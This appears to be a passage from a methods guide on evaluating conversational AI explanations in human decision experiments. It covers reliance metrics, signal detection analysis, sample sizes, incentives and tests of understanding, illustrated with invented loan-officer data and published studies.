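In the experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed in 2021, explanations often raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate. In one food-nutrition task, people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI 75% and the two together 74%. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often, as with the deceptive hotel reviews. A sign of this is that accuracy rises with agreement but never exceeds the AI's own.

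Bansal and colleagues first measured people's unassisted accuracy, then chose cases on which the AI did about equally well. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. People and the AI could therefore do better together than either did alone, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain why highlighting words didn't raise accuracy further.

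Even if people and the AI are similarly accurate, choosing between their answers can't beat the AI when people miss everything the AI misses. With the beer-review figures, at least one of them would be right 84% of the time in that case, compared with about 97% if their errors were independent. Pilot data can be used to estimate how much their errors overlap, which is an input to the human-complementary value.

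People also need some way to notice a mistake. Fok and Weld point out that verification is impossible when an AI's errors are random. If a researcher creates wrong advice by flipping some of the AI's answers at random, participants can't discover a pattern in the errors by chatting about the model. Loan cases would work better if the AI erred for a reason the loan officer could discover, such as treating a recent immigrant's short credit history as a sign of risk.

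When people can't check the advice, they tend to accept right and wrong answers alike. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The conditions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Low effort and other factors could also produce this pattern, so a researcher who sees it should examine the cases before attributing it to the conversation.

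### Pay, feedback and time

Online participants have little reason to care about an imaginary applicant, so many studies pay for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining the amount, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Very short response times and identical answers throughout suggest that the pay didn't motivate people. Accuracy that stays at the AI's own rate suggests that copying its answers was good enough.

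Bansal and colleagues designed their bonus to discourage people from copying the AI. In the review tasks, each correct answer earned five cents, with an extra 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar above 95%. Since the AI was right 84% of the time, nobody could earn the extra money by always agreeing with it. But Hullman and colleagues recommend paying people by the same rule the researcher will use to score them. A threshold bonus departs from this because someone who knows that copying will fall short has a reason to risk overriding the AI even when it is probably right.

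Feedback after each decision can teach people when the AI errs, even if they get no explanation. All the groups may then improve over the trials, and the chat group's advantage may shrink as the other groups catch up. Plotting accuracy by trial shows this improvement. Loan officers wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid, so a study meant for them should probably limit feedback to practice cases.

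Chatting also takes time, so if the chat group is more accurate but much slower, the extra time spent on each case may explain the better decisions. Adjusting for time statistically is a weak remedy because the chat caused the extra time, and the adjustment may remove part of the chat's effect. It is better to give the written-answers group the same minimum time with each case.

The last choice is whether people have to use the chat. If they don't, the study measures the effect of offering it. If only 40% of officers open the chat and it raises their accuracy by ten percentage points, the average gain for the group is four points. Researchers can detect low use by checking the logs for empty conversations. Comparing officers who used the chat with those who ignored it would not isolate the chat's effect, because more careful officers may be more likely to ask questions.

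Researchers can require participants to converse so that they can measure what happens when people do, but some participants may send filler messages just to meet the requirement. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) made participants send an AI five messages about stocks before they could finish, and stopped every chat after ten minutes. A milder option is to check that people have read the explanation. Before making a final decision, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted.

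### A worked design: forecasting bike rentals

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, combined many of these choices in one small experiment. Participants forecast hourly bike rentals, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, from facts such as temperature, wind speed and time of day. They had help from a model that builds its forecast from the contributions of individual features, which plots can show directly.

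The researchers weakened the model by training it on only part of the data. Its average error rose from about 80 rentals to about 130, and it learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. People with no special training could notice such mistakes, so they had a realistic chance of beating the model.

All 42 participants saw the model's forecasts and plots. One group could also question a language-model assistant that could run functions on the forecasting model. The other group could open written answers, which the researchers based on pretest questions and the topics the assistant was meant to cover. This comparison comes close to isolating the conversation, although the assistant could also discuss the particular forecast.

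In the learning phase, participants made 16 forecasts and got feedback after each. The model did well on eight and badly on the other eight. Participants then made a new set of forecasts without feedback or assistance. They received £7.46 plus a bonus of up to £8.00 that depended on their accuracy on these new forecasts. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. The session took 74 minutes on average.

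| | Chat | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of forecasts (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it errs | 34% | 31% |

Participants overall had an average error of 99.31, lower than the model's 120.56 on the same forecasts. No difference between chat and written answers was significant.

Beating the model doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every participant had the model, plots, feedback and some form of assistance. Most people already know that fewer people cycle in strong wind, so participants might have done as well with only the weather information and some practice. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the plots and the feedback and includes a group without assistance. They also plan to use a more realistic error rate, because the model failed on half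 the cases, which may have led people to distrust it.

The study is also limited as evidence about chat because participants used the assistant only modestly and no longer had it when they made the forecasts that counted. The experiment therefore measured what people had learned from the chat. A loan officer would have the assistant available while deciding, so a study of loan officers should keep it available too.

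Kruschel and colleagues' figures don't support their expectation that a much larger sample would not substantially change the result. They reason that the observed difference was very small, but its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance alone) was about 6.2 rentals, which is the difference of 2.86 divided by the test statistic of 0.46. The 95% interval therefore runs from the chat being about 10 rentals better to about 15 rentals worse. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals, so the chat could have increased that gain by almost half or cancelled most of it.

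A larger study might still find no difference, but we can't tell from this one. Individual participants' errors had a standard deviation of about 20 rentals, so a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five rentals.

### How many people, and how many applicants

Loan decisions need large samples too. In the invented example from the previous section, officers got 76% of decisions right, and perfect use of the file would have given 80%. Suppose a chat achieves that full gain of 0.04, and each group has 60 people who make ten decisions each. With 600 decisions per group, the standard error of the difference is

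√(0.76 × 0.24 / 600 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 600) ≈ 0.024

The true gain is less than twice the standard error, so the study has about a 39% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 people per group. If the chat achieved half the possible gain, the study would need roughly four times as many.

This calculation treats the 600 decisions as unrelated, but ten decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, which is called clustering. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error becomes 0.033, the chance of a significant result falls to about 23%, and the number of people needed rises to about 320 per group. An analysis that ignores clustering will report intervals that are too narrow.

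Decisions also cluster by item, here the applicant. A chat may help a lot with one applicant and mislead officers about another. If its effect varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.10, using the same ten applicants throughout adds an uncertainty of 0.10 / √10 ≈ 0.03 to the estimate of its average effect on new applicants. Recruiting more officers does not reduce this uncertainty, but drawing each officer's ten cases at random from a pool of 100 cuts it to 0.01. The analysis can then use a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between items.

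### When every conversation is different

Everyone in a static group reads the same text, while each person in a chat group has a different conversation. One officer may get a clear answer about credit history while another gets a confused one. The study therefore tests a particular assistant, with its model version, instructions and tools. The researcher should save every transcript and keep the assistant fixed, because if the provider updates the model halfway through, the chat group will have used two different assistants.

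Researchers can use the transcripts to check whether the groups differed only as intended. Rahman and colleagues tested whether an AI could sway people more by tailoring its arguments to their lives or its style to their personality. Its recommendations and evidence were meant to stay the same. A separate language model rated all 240 conversations without being told who was in which group, and the amount of evidence covered was equivalent within limits the researchers had set.

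Capable officers probably ask better questions, so comparing officers who had good conversations with officers who had bad ones would confuse the effect of the conversation with the effect of the officer's ability. To learn whether a certain kind of reply helps, a researcher has to assign it at random, for instance by giving two groups assistants with different instructions.

Six groups make 15 possible pairs, and each pair can be compared on accuracy, reliance, time and ratings, so researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. If they are free to choose which result to report, they can present a weak one as a discovery. In the stock experiment, matching the AI's style to people's personalities seemed to make them reconsider their choices more often, with a p-value of 0.044, which could have been reported alone. After correction for the number of decision measures tested, the p-value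 was 0.351. Researchers can limit this choice by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main comparison, the outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding people before collecting data.

The plan should also state the smallest gain that would matter. If a bank would not pay for a chat that adds fewer than two correct decisions per hundred, the study must be large enough for its interval to rule out a gain of that size. Otherwise, after a result like the one for bike rentals, the bank would not know whether the chat is useless or the study was too small.

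## Scoring decisions: accuracy, reliance and telling right advice from wrong

At the end of a two-stage loan study, the researcher knows each officer's first answer, the AI's advice, the officer's final answer and whether the applicant repaid. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. If all mistakes are equally bad, decision value is how much the explanation changes accuracy. But accuracy does not show how people reached their answers, which matters because an explanation that raises accuracy with one AI can lower it with another.

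### One hundred decisions

Take 100 invented decisions, sorted by who was right before the officer saw the advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 45 | 15 |
| Officer wrong at first | 25 | 15 |

On their own, the officers are right 60 times and the AI 70 times. There are only two possible answers, so when both are wrong they have given the same answer. They therefore disagree in 15 + 25 = 40 cases. Researchers commonly report five measures:

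- Accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all decisions
- Agreement = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions
- Switching = changes to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the advice
- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = changes from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first
- RSR (relative self-reliance) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

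Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often people's final answer matched the AI's when it was right and differed when it was wrong. That count includes people who already agreed with the AI, so Schemmer and colleagues required an answer before the advice and excluded cases where the advice confirmed it. The loan study by He and colleagues used the same two measures. However, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and no agreement on how to calculate it.

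Suppose that officers with a static explanation have an RAIR of 0.48 and an RSR of 0.60, while officers with a chat have 0.80 and 0.20. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI confirms, then

Correct decisions = 45 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR

This gives 45 + 12 + 9 = 66 for the static explanation and 45 + 20 + 3 = 68 for the chat.

| | Static explanation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 45% | 80% |
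| Agreement | 78% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |

The chat group scored higher, although its members gave up 12 of the 15 right answers that the AI disagreed with. Neither group reached the AI's score of 70, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would do better to use the AI without the officers.

Now suppose the AI gets worse. The officer and the AI are both right 35 times, only the officer is right 25 times, only the AI is right 15 times, and both are wrong 25 times. The officers still get 60 right alone, but the AI now gets only 50. With the same RAIR and RSR, officers make 57.2 correct decisions with the static explanation and 52 with the chat. The ranking has reversed, and both groups do worse than officers without AI.

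Compared with the static explanation, the chat gains 0.32 of a correct decision for each case where only the AI is right and loses 0.40 for each case where only the officer is right. It wins when there are more than 1.25 of the former for each of the latter. A study should therefore report all four counts as well as the rates, so that a reader can work out what would happen with a different AI. (That calculation assumes people would behave in the same way with it, which they may not.)

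*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found such a trade-off in real data. Explanations that included similar examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but to an RSR somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points lower than with no explanation.

A chat study needs to check the formula's assumption about confirmed answers. A good conversation might reveal a fact that changes the officer's mind when she and the AI are both wrong, and a bad one might talk her out of an answer that both had right. RAIR and RSR leave out all of these cases. Accuracy includes them, so the researcher should examine them if accuracy doesn't match the formula's prediction.

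### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

RSR and RAIR have to be read together. People can get a high RSR by recognising bad advice or just by rarely changing their minds, and a high RAIR by judging advice well or by accepting all of it.

The chat group switched to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Switching at random 80% of the time would have given the same 68 correct decisions on average. The static group switched in 18 of 40 disagreements. Switching that often at random would give 64.5 correct decisions on average, and they got 66. The static group was therefore slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, even though its accuracy was lower.

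Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, puts numbers on this difference. It treats correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. The hit rate H is how often people accept correct advice, and the false-alarm rate F is how often they accept wrong advice. Among disagreements, H is the RAIR and F is 1 − RSR. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas:

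d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Under the theory's assumptions, each piece of advice seems more or less credible to the person, and right advice tends to seem more credible than wrong advice. The credibility of each kind follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap and have equal width. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between their peaks. When it is zero, people can't tell right advice from wrong. The person accepts any advice that seems more credible than some cut-off. The criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off and measures acceptance bias. People lean towards accepting advice when c is negative and towards rejecting it when c is positive.

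The static group has a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.15, while the chat group has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84. The chat group was more accurate only because the chat made officers more willing to accept the AI's advice, and the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it.

Real people often err in the other direction. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent but were strongly reluctant to switch. Out of every 100 cases, 21 were disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 were disagreements in which it was wrong. People resolved between 17 and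 18 of these disagreements correctly, fewer than the 21 they would have got right by always adopting the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues compared this with asking a second person, who had not seen the advice, to settle each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than with advice. They attribute the lower accuracy with advice partly to poor discrimination. But by the same formulas, the second person's d′ is about 0.48, hardly better than with advice, while c is −0.31. On these averages, most of the difference seems to come from how readily people accepted the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues also found no consistent rise in discrimination across 16 groups that saw explanations.

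The same check changes how one reads the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced their measures. Their 200 participants each judged 16 hotel reviews, with advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the influential words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). In disagreements with the AI, the group without highlights switched 29.6% of the time when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so d′ was only 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it was high because people didn't switch much, whether the advice was right or wrong.

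With the highlights, d′ was 0.23. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not just accepting more advice, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. Their argument is too strong, since a real drop can be too small for a study to detect. Each rate had a standard error of about three percentage points, so the rise in d′ is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

### An experiment with used cars

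*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how to apply these ideas when participants don't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw photographs, a list of specifications and the AI's advice all at once. The advice was right for 75% of the cars, according to three car experts. Half the participants also got a short written explanation. Separately, half saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its combined verdict.

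Without first answers, the researchers couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR, but they could still count how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas for d′ and c to those rates.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Combined verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
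| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| c | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.51 |

Explanations significantly increased how often people followed correct advice. They also reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, but not significantly. This doesn't show that explanations did no harm when the advice was wrong, because only a quarter of the cars came with wrong advice and the estimate for them is much less certain. The direct test showed no sign that the effect of explanations on adherence depended on whether the AI was right (p ≈ 0.4), so the small rise in d′ may well be chance. The separate verdicts did not change d′ but made people more willing to accept advice.

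Accuracy still rose by about three percentage points with explanations. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right,

Accuracy = p × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

Explanations raised the first share by 4.7 percentage points and lowered the second by 2.3. If both shifts are real and would stay the same with a different AI, the change in accuracy is 4.7p − 2.3(1 − p). At p = 0.75, this is a gain of 2.9 points. It reaches zero at p = 2.3 ÷ 7.0, or about 0.33, so explanations would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about a third of the time. The same calculation for the separate verdicts gives a break-even point of 55%.

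An AI accurate enough to deploy can still be wrong more often than right for some groups. For example, it might be right for 70% of all loan applicants but only 30% of those who recently moved from abroad. An explanation that makes officers accept more of its advice would then improve decisions on average but worsen them for that group, so it is worth calculating accuracy separately for such groups.

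The experiment also suggests that seeing the AI's two separate verdicts match persuaded people to accept its advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. A match was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct. Yet people overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice when they could see that the verdicts matched, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

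These d′ values are not comparable with those from two-stage studies, because d′ in a one-stage study mixes skill at the task with skill at judging advice. For example, someone who ignores the AI and judges 65% of cars correctly, whether or not the AI is right, will match it on 65% of the cars it gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.77. Comparing randomly assigned groups is still fair, but a group's d′ on its own is a poor measure of how well people judge advice.

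A simpler check for one-stage studies needs only the AI's accuracy and the rate of agreement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that someone who follows a share A of the advice without regard to its quality can expect an accuracy of

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If people follow the AI at random and it is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises with how often they follow it but never exceeds the AI's own accuracy. This calculation has been applied to an earlier experiment that compared static with interactive explanations, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People followed the AI in 85.9% of cases with static explanations and 87.9% with interactive ones. Following it that often at random would give accuracies of 62.5% and 63.2%, but their actual accuracies were 61.5% and 60.7%. Neither kind of explanation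 seems to have helped them pick out the AI's mistakes.

### How few cases the rates rest on

RAIR and RSR each use only some of the disagreements. In the first invented mix, 60 officers who make ten decisions each produce 600 decisions, but only about 150 count towards RAIR and 90 towards RSR. An RSR of 0.60 from 90 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.70, before allowing for similarities among decisions by the same officer.

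The problem is much worse for individual officers. If cases arrive at random in those proportions, about one officer in five will have no case from which to calculate RSR, and many others will have only one or two. Averaging the officers' scores gives an officer with one case as much weight as an officer with five. Dropping officers without a score is no better, because they tend to be the ones who shared the AI's mistakes. It makes more sense to analyse individual decisions in a mixed model and report the number of cases behind each rate.

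d′ has a further difficulty, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A usual remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used to score how well people recognised AI teammates, is to add half a case to the count and one case to the total:

H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (number of correct pieces of advice + 1)

The same adjustment applies to the false-alarm rate. It makes the formula work, but it can't supply missing information. An officer who receives two pieces of right advice and accepts both, then receives one piece of wrong advice and rejects it, gets a d′ of 1.6, an excellent score based on only three decisions.

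Chance can also produce complementary performance. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on seven of ten decisions and a person who follows its advice on seven of the ten, chosen at random. The person outperforms the AI about 18% of the time. A study that counts how many participants outperformed the AI should compare that count with the number expected by chance.

Another problem with the denominators is that they depend on first answers, which explanations can also affect after a few cases. An officer who learns from an early chat that short credit histories can mislead may get a later applicant right before she sees any advice. That case then no longer counts towards RAIR, although the chat helped. Plotting accuracy on first answers over the course of the study would reveal this.

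### When one mistake costs more than another

The bank in the earlier example loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose the static group's 34 errors are 10 loans to people who default and 24 refusals of people who would have repaid, while the chat group's 32 errors are 16 of each kind. If each wrong refusal costs the bank one unit and each default costs four, the chat group's errors cost 16 × 4 + 16 = 80 units and the static group's cost 10 × 4 + 24 = 64, even though the chat group makes fewer errors.

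In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on such costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for people who work with automated classifiers. For the loan officer, it also depends on the AI's advice. If she would refuse and the AI recommends approval, she should accept the advice only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. If she would approve and the AI recommends refusal, she should accept it as soon as the chance of default exceeds 20%. A single c for all the advice would average these two sensible habits and describe neither, so RAIR, RSR and c should be calculated separately for advice to approve and advice to refuse.

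Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another approach, the F-score, which machine-learning researchers use to balance two kinds of error. Their version can weigh following wrong advice more heavily than overriding right advice. That suits a regulator who worries about blind acceptance, but not the bank, whose losses depend on whether its borrowers default, regardless of who suggested the loan. The score also gives no direct credit for correctly overriding the AI, which is the main reason for having an officer there. If the costs are known, adding them up is simpler.

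### Confidence and time

A chat may change how sure people are without changing what they decide. This matters if the bank sends doubtful cases to a senior colleague. *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, recorded confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Such a scale can show whether confidence rose, but not whether the rise was justified, because a "5" doesn't correspond to a known probability of being right.

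Asking for a probability allows a proper scoring rule, one under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score:

Penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

The penalty is the squared difference between an officer's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if her decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. An officer who is 70% sure minimises her expected penalty by saying 70%. If the penalty were the absolute difference, she would do best to say 100%, so the choice of rule matters when pay depends on the penalty.

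Suppose that a chat leaves the officers' accuracy at 68% but raises everyone's stated confidence from 60% to 80%. A questionnaire would show only that they felt surer. The average penalty rises slightly, from 0.224 to 0.232, because the officers go from 8 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident.

The results should also include decision time. Fok and Weld count cheaper or faster decisions as a possible benefit of working with an AI, and they note that interactive explanations usually take more effort. If the chat takes two minutes longer per file than the static explanation and adds two correct decisions per hundred, each extra correct decision takes an extra 100 minutes of an officer's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the loans. Medians describe decision times better than averages do, because one participant who takes a break can distort an average.

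### Judging the outcome or the strategy

RAIR and RSR measure reliance by how each case turned out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. They imagine two loan applications with the same contents and the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which measures whether the person followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than she was.

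The same strategy can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In the first invented mix, the AI is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements. An officer who can't tell which ones should always accept its answer, which makes her right 70 times in 100. This is the best strategy available to her, yet her RSR is zero, the worst possible. In the second mix, the AI is right in only 15 of the 40, so she should always keep her own answer, and her RAIR will be zero.

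Grading the strategy takes more data than grading outcomes, because the researcher needs to know how often the AI is right in cases that look the same to the officer. That means deciding which cases count as the same and collecting enough of them. If the AI is right in 35% of disagreements about recent immigrants, an officer who keeps her own answer on all of them is following the best strategy, even though outcome grading would mark 35% of those decisions as mistakes.

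This objection matters less when comparing randomly assigned groups. Good and bad luck should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in RSR still shows that the explanation changed what people did. But a perfect score can't serve as the standard under outcome grading. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people usually can't reach an RAIR and RSR of 1, because some of an AI's errors are random.

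Reliance scores also don't measure how good people are at the task. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who sort images into a thousand categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose answers are easy to check. Both accept its answer exactly when it is right, so their reliance is nearly perfect. Alone, one of them is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI's help, they reach 82% and 55%.

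*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* keeps what is useful in both standards by separating two losses, which need different remedies. The first comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second from failing to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Officers who follow a good AI too rarely may need only a statement of its accuracy, which helped Lai and Tan's participants more than any explanation did. If they can't tell when its advice is right, they need information that distinguishes one case from another, and a chat that only makes the AI more convincing won't provide it.

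## Measuring understanding and perceived helpfulness

If a conversational explanation fails to improve loan officers' decisions, the officers may have misunderstood it, or they may have understood it and found nothing they could use. Decision scores can be the same in both cases, so to find out which happened, researchers have to test what the officers learned about the model. Asking people for their opinions is easier, and Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) noted in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* that studies of conversational explanations had mostly relied on this.

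### What the questionnaires ask

The loan study by He and colleagues used typical questions. After ten decisions, participants rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with statements about four qualities of the explanations.

| Quality | What the statements claim | Why agreement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The explanations gave enough reasons for the advice and conveyed its uncertainty | People can't easily notice what an explanation leaves out |
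| Coherence | The explanations matched the person's expectations | An accurate account of a strange model should surprise people |
| Clarity | The explanations were clear enough to inform the decision | A false explanation can be perfectly clear |
| Usefulness | The explanations were useful for the final decision | Nobody sees what she would have decided without them |

The coherence statement is the oddest, because it measures whether the explanations were "consistent with your initial expectations". Suppose an error in the training data causes the loan model to count a high income against applicants. An explanation that revealed this would score badly on coherence, even though it might be very valuable to the officer.

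He et al. also used three scales from a standard trust-in-automation questionnaire, which cover how reliable and competent the system seems, how understandable and predictable it seems, and how much the person trusts it overall. These scales measure how much people trust the system, but not how much they should. If an AI is right 70% of the time, it is hard to say whether a trust score of 3.5 out of 5 is too high or too low.

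Trust ratings also depend heavily on the person giving them. In the same study, people's general readiness to trust automated systems correlated at 0.77 with their trust in this AI and at 0.42 with how useful they found the explanations. Random assignment should balance this between groups, but in a small study one group can easily end up with more trusting people. Measuring general trust before participants use the AI, then adjusting for it in the analysis, helps correct for this.

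Trust ratings from different studies may not measure the same thing, because some questionnaires ask about trust in the AI's prediction and others about trust in the explanation method. A good chat about a bad model should raise trust in the chat and lower trust in the model, so researchers should ask about each separately.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without a written interpretation by a language model. The text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. The experiment didn't test participants' understanding, so we can't tell whether the text taught them something about the models or only made the charts less intimidating.

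The text was also partly promotional, because Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. Its text about a circuit-board inspection chart reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that could raise people's trust even if they didn't understand the chart. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But each person rated both on the same page, and someone who liked the text could have rated both higher. People who rated the text as more helpful did not show larger gains in perceived understanding or trust.

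### Testing what people understood

The most direct test of understanding is to have people predict what the model will do in new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The loan officer, for example, would read new files and predict what the AI will advise.

She can predict the AI's answers fairly well without knowing anything about the AI. In the first invented mix of 100 decisions, her own answer matched the AI's 60 times, so she would score 60% by judging the applicants herself. A researcher can address this by giving the test both before and after the explanations, or by choosing cases where the AI departs from common sense. Replacing the human participants with language models saves money but makes the problem worse, because a model can answer without using the explanation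 at all.

A prediction test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a language model that explains its own advice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports such a test with 28 students.

A ranking test checks whether people know which features matter most. He and colleagues scored theirs with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure often used for search engines, which gives more weight to items near the top of a list. Each participant named three of the eleven features. The feature with the largest SHAP contribution, positive or negative, earned 11 points, the next earned 10, and so on down to 1. The usual formula then discounts the later choices:

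DCG = r₁ + r₂ / log₂3 + r₃ / log₂4

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the features in the order the person named them. Suppose an officer names credit history, loan amount and income, which SHAP ranks first, fourth and second. These features earn 11, 8 and 10 points, so the officer's DCG is 11 + 8/1.585 + 10/2 = 21.05. A perfect list would get 11 + 10/1.585 + 9/2 = 21.81. The officer's nDCG is therefore 21.05/21.81 = 0.97.

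This is further from perfect than it sounds, because someone who names three features at random earns 6 points for each on average, which gives an nDCG of about 0.59. Papers should therefore report that baseline with their scores.

The wording of the question was a bigger problem. He and colleagues asked people which features had influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with the features that had influenced the model. An officer who knows that the model relies on credit history, but sensibly disregards it for an applicant who has just arrived from abroad, would therefore score lower than someone who adopts the model's reasons. Consistent with this concern, higher scores were correlated with greater accuracy (0.33) but more strongly with agreeing with the AI (0.47), and they were also associated with a lower RSR (−0.30). Asking "which features did the AI rely on most?" would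 test understanding more directly.

Other tests are closer to what people need to do when making decisions with AI. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) asked people to choose the most accurate of three models based on the models' explanations. In the bike-rental experiment, Kruschel and colleagues asked people to identify the range of a feature's values in which the model made large errors. This last test seems the most relevant to a loan officer, because knowing where an AI makes errors gives the officer a reason to overrule it there.

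### With or without the assistant

When people can consult the assistant during a test, their scores may not show what they remember. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the part of an older system that interprets questions and words the replies, but left the underlying explanations unchanged. They then had 30 people answer questions with a conversational system open. People answered more accurately and in fewer turns with the new version. This shows that they could find answers more easily, but they could have copied an answer from the screen and soon forgotten it.

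In the bike-rental experiment, by contrast, people took the tests from memory, without the assistant. An officer who always has the assistant at hand has little need to memorise SHAP values, but she needs to remember enough to recognise which files she should ask about. A test taken with the assistant open may not measure this if the test supplies all the questions. It makes sense to give both tests, starting with the one without the assistant, because using the assistant first could teach people the answers.

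### Two early comparisons of dialogue and reading

Two studies from before language-model assistants became common are still among the clearest attempts to test whether dialogue improves understanding.

In an April 2023 experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, participants learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first guessed its predictions for several people without help. They then studied related cases, with explanations after each, and finally guessed the predictions for the original people again, without explanations. One group received all the explanations as a written report. The other clicked on questions in a menu and read the same kinds of answers in a chat window, so the groups differed mainly in whether they chose what to read.

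The dialogue group understood the model better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the published statistic, a random member of that group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in self-rated understanding, in confidence, or on the practice questions that followed each explanation.

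One weakness is that only 107 of the 200 participants remained in the analysis. The researchers had added an irrelevant feature called "Work Life Balance" and dropped anyone who used it to justify a prediction. They did this to exclude inattentive people, but relying on an irrelevant feature is also a sign of misunderstanding the model. The filter may therefore have removed some participants whose misunderstanding the test was supposed to detect, which could have biased the results in favour of either group.

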